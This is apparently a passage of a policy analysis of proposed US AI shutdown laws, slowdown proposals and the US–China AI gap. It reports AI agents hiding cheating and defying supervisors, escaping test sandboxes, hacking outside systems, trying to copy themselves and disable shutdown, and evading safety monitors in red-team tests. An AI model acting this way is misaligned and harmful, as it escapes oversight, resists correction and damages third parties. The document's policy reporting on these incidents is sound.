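At Anthropic's rate, $20 million is a little over two hours of revenue. The comparison between the two labs is rough because they have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Based on their third-quarter revenue, the fine is a somewhat larger but still modest share of a day's revenue, about 18% for OpenAI and 11% for Anthropic.

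The maximum fine for defying an order comes to $7.3 billion over a full year. Paying it would cost a system's owner more than giving up the system's revenue, unless the system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year. The maximum fine for violating the general requirements comes to only $730 million over a year, not far above the threshold for coverage.

However, revenue overstates a company's incentive to disobey. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI cover each company's whole business, while an order might stop only one model and leave customers free to switch to another. A shutdown would also save the cost of running the system. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still making a net loss in the third quarter. Compared with the profit a company would give up, the fine would be larger than the table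 suggests.

Before imposing a fine, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, then weigh the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its good faith and whether it disclosed the problem voluntarily. A company would not be liable for a trivial violation, or for one caused by a technical defect, if it corrected the problem within 30 days of discovery.

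That grace period makes sense for a late form or a faulty log, but the draft applies it to the whole section, including the emergency provisions. Read literally, it would protect a company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency because of a technical defect, as long as the company fixed the defect within 30 days. This seems to conflict with the bill's purpose and looks like a drafting oversight. Congress could fix it by excluding emergency orders from the grace period.

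The draft contains no criminal penalties and no personal liability for executives, but it lets the Secretary refer a past, current or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in a federal district court for "appropriate relief". That could include an injunction ordering the company to comply, and a company that disobeyed it would risk contempt of court. For the largest labs, this is probably a stronger threat than $20 million a day.

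## The case for slowing or pausing frontier development

Under Lieu's bill, the government could act only after an incident such as a loss of control or serious unintended harm. People who want to slow frontier development think this could be too late, because some failures might be impossible to undo. They argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the models. They conclude that society can't count on catching failures as they happen, and that companies have to build more capable models more slowly or stop for a while.

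People who accept this argument want different things. Amodei wants AI companies to keep training new models, but more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a legal pause on advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, roughly defined as AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development.

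### Why a shutdown power might come too late

The best evidence for the argument is how fast AI capabilities are growing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon," the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. On November 20, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year, for example from two hours to 20.

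AI itself seems to be causing much of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Researchers call this use of AI to build better AI recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei gave it and the Hugging Face breach as his two reasons for slowing down.

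The evidence that control is falling behind comes from developers' admissions and from incidents, not from METR's numbers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei conceded in September that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

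Sanders's office also cites incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* described. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments and got into three organizations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access.

Containment has therefore failed at three leading developers, but some of the causes were ordinary. Meta's failure came from a configuration mistake, and Amodei blamed incidents at Anthropic partly on poor filtering of broken training environments. Companies might be able to fix such faults without slowing down. Amodei answers that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own and take enough time to make its models safe.

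A shutdown would not necessarily come too late. Most of the incidents listed in Lieu's bill do not require any harm to have occurred, so the government could step in before a disaster. But somebody would have to notice the incident first, which is less likely if agents conceal what they are doing.

Amodei's main example is a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer could switch off its own servers, but that would not necessarily free the computers the swarm had already hijacked.

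There is much less evidence that some failures would be irreversible, because no such failure has happened. Supporters rely on expert judgment instead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast AI 2027, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

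Forecasts like these could be badly wrong, but even a modest chance of a permanent loss of control could justify a delay. The argument does, however, depend on AI improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will improve and what it will be able to do. Someone who expects future models to resemble today's has little reason to want more than a good way to shut them down.

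A slowdown helps only if companies use the time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits human intentions, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

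According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on better operations (such as monitoring and sandboxing), alignment, research into what happens inside models, and better tests. Better tests are needed because a capable model might recognize a test and behave well only during it. If tests were already reliable, regulators could require companies to pass them before release, and there would be less need to slow development.

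### Amodei's plan to pace development

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' safety work. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

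Anthropic committed only to allowing outside evaluators. As Infobae pointed out, letting outsiders watch does not slow development, and the rest of the plan depended on other people. For example, competitors that agree to limit their own progress risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to grant an exemption.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress write the slowdown into law. His outline has five elements, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* described in more detail:

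- risk assessments for models that companies train and use internally, as well as for those they sell
- tests and audits by government agencies or authorized outside organizations, which could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a model from going straight on to build its own successor without human involvement
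- a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards

The power to block training is the clearest difference between this outline and Lieu's bill. A regulator could use it before a model existed. But it would slow only companies whose safety work fell behind, so it might hardly affect a developer with excellent safeguards.

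Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. Guthrie would agree with much of this. He and Amodei disagree about whether the government should do anything about the pace of development short of stopping it. On state law, Amodei is closer to Lieu. He wants federal safety rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and not to weaken companies' existing liability for harm.

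Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, La Nación reported.

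Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also departs from his September position, under which nearly everything that would slow development depended on competitors or governments.

But outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

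Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 share prospectus. That makes the announcement less dramatic but the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. According to the post, something probably did change.

Other critics object to giving companies this role at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race Anthropic was winning. A coordinated slowdown could help whichever company was ahead when it began.

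In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also reports that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. These are good reasons to distrust a voluntary slowdown, but weaker objections to one required by law. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution.

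### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar don't trust the companies to set the pace. When they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, Sanders said that anyone speeding toward a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just ease off the gas, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The bill combines a temporary pause with permanent prohibitions, including a ban on superintelligence. Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, they would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

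The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release referred to AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. A system that equaled people without surpassing them would fit only the earlier description. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity.

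The bill would forbid much more than superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits that might bring superintelligence closer. According to Reason's critical reading of the text, *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

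Read literally, this would ban AI already in use. The sponsors' own press release claimed that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and Reason used the claim against them. METR's estimate, the best evidence for the slowdown argument, also implies that the ban would cover current frontier models. If AI has helped Anthropic to double its rate of improvement, the models responsible arguably accelerate research "greatly".

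Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause weaker systems, but its ban on possessing any system with a precursor trait is hard to reconcile with a temporary pause that leaves existing technology alone. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might keep some current models legal if developers could remove those capabilities.

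The bill also covers systems that a company uses only internally, while Lieu's bill does not cover them if the company keeps all its models to itself. This matters if the main danger is AI that builds better AI, because that work would happen inside a company before any customer had access.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. By comparison, Lieu's bill has only civil fines.

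Sanders and Casar also want an international ban, and the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue one. Casar called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", but the American pause would begin without one. According to MeriTalk, he argued that safeguards at home would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. The same day, Guthrie called that sort of expectation naive.

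A treaty could also slow development without banning superintelligence. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, a verified agreement between the United States and China would prohibit rapid leaps driven by automated AI research. Progress would continue at roughly its historical pace, reaching superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years.

Some AI company employees back the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Others share the sponsors' fears but think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted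 "a more measured approach".

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. It would presumably be much easier to defend than the full ban, though its drafters would have to define the term, which the September bill uses once without defining. Amodei's waiting period targets the same process but would make companies wait only two or three months, while Casar would not let the process continue until people had "better control on the situation".

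### A halt to all frontier development

In the first week of December, Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Phil Aroneanu, the group's executive director, said a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, CityNews reported.

That reason supports a temporary halt, so Irreplaceable may be closer to Sanders and Casar than its demand suggests. A complete halt is attractive mainly because it is simple. Regulators would not have to decide whether a model's safeguards matched its capabilities, as they would under Amodei's plan, or whether it had one of six precursor traits. They would still have to decide which models count as frontier, and the halt would stop useful work along with dangerous work. Guthrie's argument against a pause also fits this version best.

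### Support for a slowdown crosses party lines

House Democratic leaders disagreed about slowing AI, though perhaps less than their statements suggest. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reported that on September 14, Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading AI figures were saying about "slowing things down". Three weeks later Lieu, the vice chair of Jeffries's caucus, ruled out slowing AI. But Jeffries did not endorse a pause, and he was referring to proposals like Amodei's, which would not stop development.

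Some people on the right also support restrictions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at the same Washington conference as Sanders on September 15, and both wanted to restrict AI. Bannon used language similar to Sanders's, saying that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

But Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to make a deal with President Xi Jinping to slow AI development, while Bannon wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party away from every part of the AI industry, according to The New Republic. They might support the same domestic limits, but the kind of treaty Casar wants would probably divide them.

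Most Americans share the concern behind a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast", though that figure doesn't measure how many would support a pause or accept its downsides.

Some people who want stronger limits, such as Leahy of ControlAI, also support Lieu's bill. The two positions are consistent because a slowdown would still leave powerful models running, and any of them could go wrong. Someone who fears that a shutdown will come too late for future systems can still want the power to shut down the systems companies run today.

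## The case against a federal shutdown mandate

Amodei and Sanders want Congress to go further than a shutdown power. Other critics of Lieu's bill don't want Congress to require shutdown controls, though they disagree about what it should do instead. President Trump and Speaker Johnson see no need for new legal duties on AI companies. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, wants Congress to study the subject before legislating. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, expects that a mandate would hold safety back and that officials would misuse it. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants a mandate for monitoring instead.

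### Existing powers and self-policing

Neither Trump nor Johnson has defended his view at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. AI companies can already switch off their models, and they have obvious reasons to do so when one misbehaves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on September 14 that "most labs have different ways of being able to pull the plug", according to KBC's *Trump says AI safety fears a 'hoax'*.

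Companies have also improved these controls without a law requiring it. In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) described how OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets a customer halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs to keep working.

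The government has also shown that it can get a model switched off without a kill switch law. Its June 12 export controls on two Anthropic models applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

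The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. He argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Export controls are also a poor tool for stopping a rogue system, because they govern who may receive a technology. Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept both models running for Americans if it had been able to verify nationality.

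Clark's remarks also cause problems for Trump's side. He thought society might eventually want rules on shutdown, and that a kill switch that a third party can check might need to be mandatory. The phrase "most labs" also allows that a lab may have no reliable way to shut its systems down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made that point for the bill's supporters, saying that "no law guarantees" that the companies can shut their systems down, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported in July.

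Johnson argued that Congress is less qualified than the industry to write AI rules. Even if he is right, that is a better reason to let engineers design the controls than to let companies operate without any.

### What Trump has said about a kill switch

Despite his hostility to regulation, Trump said in an April interview on Fox Business that there "should be" a kill switch for AI, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). The article calls the switch "government-mandated", but the only words it quotes from him on the subject are "should be", and it notes that he gave no details of how the switch would work or who would control it.

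By early September he seemed to think the problem was already solved. "We always have something to stop them," he said in remarks that Scribner quoted, and he called it "a little gear". Within days he was dismissing the safety fears and the need for new guardrails.

These statements are consistent if Trump assumes that people will always be able to stop a machine they dislike. On that assumption, a kill switch is a good idea but a law requiring one is unnecessary. He does not commit himself for or against a particular bill in any of these remarks.

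### The September 29 accord

The administration's alternative to legislation is a 308-word voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. Under it, advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, according to the Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast republished. Trump called it "almost a constitution" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

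The accord fits a wider policy of asking companies to cooperate. By June, Trump had also signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. A voluntary approach lets companies start at once and change their methods as the models change, without waiting for an agency to rewrite a rule. OpenAI said after the signing that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators.

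David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and said it left the companies a lot of freedom. He said new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other, and he expected serious safety challenges soon. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed out that the new accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden.

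Internal monitoring also depends on employees being able to report bad news. In the week of the Guthrie and Lieu remarks, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a company that monitors itself employs the people who do the monitoring. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that even outside evaluators can come under undue pressure when the company hires them.

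Anthropic gave the accord an early test on October 9, when it disclosed that its agents had meddled with U.S. government websites. Defenders of self-policing can fairly point out that the company came forward voluntarily, but the White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional". If officials believe that, they have accepted much of Robinson's argument, because a voluntary accord contains no penalty for a company that stays silent. Existing law does reach these companies, since the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, but such an investigation is probably too slow to help in an emergency.

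### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects.

Kennedy told his colleagues that anyone selling "an advanced AI model" in the United States should have to give it a kill switch, Anews reported. Companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using the switch. He warned that, in the worst case, a model that improved itself could escape effective human control. He said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety, and he called the switch "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*.

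Paul objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He worried that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay, and Paul's objection blocked the bill.

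Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" for senators to regulate a whole industry in one day on the floor. He wanted to hear from people in the industry first and debate how regulation should work, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). This is a serious objection to Kennedy's procedure, which would have let the Senate pass a new duty on a large industry without debate or a chance to amend it.

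The objection about doctors depends on what counts as an advanced model and who has to build the switch. In the remarks Anews reported, Kennedy gave no threshold for size, cost or revenue. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, says the bill would require AI developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down in an emergency. If "developers" means the companies that train frontier models, a firm that builds prescription software on top of one would have no switch to build, but if it includes everyone who sells a product containing AI, Paul is right to worry. A cost or revenue threshold in the bill would settle which firms have to build a switch.

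The House bill has thresholds of that kind, so his medical example mostly fails, because few makers of prescription software would earn the required $500 million a year from a frontier model. The search engine example is stronger, since a company as large as Google could plausibly earn that much from a search product built on a frontier model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also lower the $500 million threshold.

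However, Paul's example raises a problem that thresholds don't solve. A hospital's software might run on a frontier model that belongs to another company. If that company shut the model down, the software would stop working too, even though its maker had no duties under the law. Backup systems would help, but the U.S. House draft does not require them.

Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but replied that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts". The record partly supports him. Fox News recalled that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI. Congress has passed no guardrails on AI development since. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the day before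 Kennedy's attempt that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". A study committee with a short deadline and a promised vote would have addressed both men's concerns better than either of their proposals.

### Thierer's argument that a mandate could reduce safety

Thierer said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the system involved in the Hugging Face breach "was directed to do something, and then did it", and that it found security flaws along the way. He accepts that the breach raised legitimate concerns but doesn't think it justifies a government mandate. Lieu describes the breach in much the same way but finds that kind of single-mindedness alarming.

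Thierer mainly argues that a mandate would weaken companies' incentive to compete on safety, which they now have to some degree. Once the government defines an acceptable shutdown control, a company that meets the definition can tell customers and courts that it has done its duty, and it gains less by doing more. Every company then settles at a "lowest common denominator", and the public trusts what Thierer calls "a sort of false baseline of safety".

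The House bill is needlessly vulnerable to this argument because it would not require a company to prove in advance that its controls worked. Customers could easily mistake compliance for evidence that the switch is reliable. But a stricter bill, with the kind of outside checks Clark suggested, might fix this.

Supporters can also answer that a legal minimum matters most for companies that would otherwise do the least about safety. MuleSoft could still sell a better kill switch than the law required. A mandate would make AI less safe overall only if careful companies cut back by more than careless ones improved, and Thierer offers no evidence that they would.

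His example is commercial drones. He argues that the United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. Drones deliver blood to remote villages in Africa, but American rules prevent the same service in the United States. The example shows how regulation can hold back a useful technology, which is a different problem from a false baseline. It also fits Lieu's bill poorly, because the draft does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The Sanders–Casar bill does, so the comparison is a better argument against that bill.

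### Misuse and new security risks

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion right away, and "far more likely" that it would use the law wrongly or cause new problems.

He is probably right about speed. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to complete several steps before issuing an order, while OpenAI gives its own staff 30 minutes. In a fast attack, the company would almost always have to act first. This weakens the case for government orders, but not for requiring companies to maintain the controls, which is all Kennedy proposed.

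The danger of misuse is harder to estimate. Thierer says any government kill switch over a communications technology raises a First Amendment problem, because officials could use it to suppress speech. A 2010 proposal by lawmakers for an "internet kill switch" in severe emergencies failed partly because of that fear.

A more recent dispute gives the worry some support. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models because it feared they could be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and called it a "radical left, woke company", Financial Express reported. A president that angry with a developer might be tempted to use a shutdown power against its products.

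The supporters' best reply is Rozenshtein's point that the government already has great power over these models and few rules for using it. Lieu's bill would at least require a listed incident, a proportionate response and a route to court. But the draft only adds a section to the Homeland Security Act, so it would leave the export controls unchanged. An administration that wanted to punish a company could still use those controls, which have fewer conditions.

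Some security specialists worry more about intruders abusing a shutdown power than about officials doing so. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, and argues that mandated controls would create new weaknesses. One practitioner told Computer Weekly that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom.

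The Clipper comparison is loose, because the House bill gives the government no direct access to a company's systems. Companies also already have shutdown controls that attackers could target, with or without a law. A forged order is the more convincing danger, because a company facing fines of up to $20 million a day would be under pressure to obey quickly. An impostor could exploit that pressure unless the department had a secure way to authenticate its orders. Kory Daniels of the security firm LevelBlue told Computer Weekly that recent events showed why developers should design such safeguards into advanced systems from the outset.

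The CyberScoop article calls on Congress to mandate red-teaming, strengthen security requirements and set clear liability rules, rather than leave companies to police themselves. These measures would put more legal duties on companies than Trump or Johnson has been willing to accept.

### Gates's case for monitoring first

Gates told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and make themselves impossible to shut down. He added that the kill switch debate "sort of shows how nontechnical various people are". Giella reported that Gates thinks policymakers should focus on mandatory monitoring instead.

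If a company can already stop any system it runs, a law requiring that ability changes little. Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder. OpenAI's experience supports his point. According to Scribner, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. A better off switch would have helped during that day only if someone had known to use it.

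Supporters first answer that Gates himself said "not yet". Semafor noted in July that models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown switch. Those attempts don't show that models can succeed, and Gates may well be right about current systems. But Congress legislates slowly, and a requirement would come too late if models had already learned to evade shutdown.

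Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its monitors ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks evaded the monitors in all ten tests, and the monitors caught only eight every time. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. Those attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior. But they do show that a capable system might get past a government that relied on monitoring alone.

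In practice the two safeguards work together. At OpenAI, for example, an alert leads to a pause. Lieu's bill requires a way to stop a system but not the monitoring needed to know when to stop it. Another bipartisan proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Reps. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, comes closer to what Gates wants. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and letting people revoke their access.

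## Would an American slowdown reduce the danger or hand China the lead?

Guthrie argues against a pause on the grounds that China would keep developing AI if the United States stopped, that it could catch up during the pause, and that a pause both countries had agreed to would be too hard to enforce. One of these claims can be true without the others. If China continued but needed two years to catch up, for example, the United States could still stop for six months and keep its lead.

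### Whether China would continue

China's government has given no sign that it would voluntarily follow an American slowdown. In reply to Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). According to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report *Китай отговори*, Beijing enforces strict rules on AI at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

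Beijing's rejection is weaker evidence for Guthrie than it looks, because Amodei's essay called for China to cooperate on slowing down and also for Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China so that America stayed ahead. Beijing might respond quite differently to an offer that bound both countries equally.

Chinese officials have called for managing AI risk, but these statements don't commit China to training models more slowly. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage the risks, though those he listed included threats to political security and ideological stability as well as to critical infrastructure. President Xi has called for a global governance framework. Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI governance on September 24, but on December 1 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo heads,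 still described a slowdown deal as something to negotiate.

Chinese companies seem to intend to keep developing more advanced AI. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Smaller developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more, so they would have a reason to continue even if Beijing were indifferent.

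In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China would keep racing and win if America slowed down "complete BS". The companies' conduct is evidence against him, at least without a deal. Guthrie is probably right that China would carry on if the United States simply stopped.

Lifland would take that risk to find out. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. If Beijing proved determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

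### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14. The gap seems to have narrowed since. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

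That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that a joint American and British government assessment had already put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

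By November the gap was probably growing again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the difference came from a recent change in the index's method. The article predicted a gap of up to nine months.

Guthrie wrote in his 2025 essay that many Chinese companies had technology "nearly at parity" with that of American ones. But if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, a developer 6.5 months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a third as long. The true American lead may be larger than Epoch AI's estimate, which dates models by their public release. American companies often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese ones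 tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

China's main handicap is computing power. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That compares only two sites, but the gap between the two countries' labs is similar. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, ChinaTalk reports.

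In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn the extra power into AI without advanced chips and memory. Qian also doubts that talent would close the gap. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

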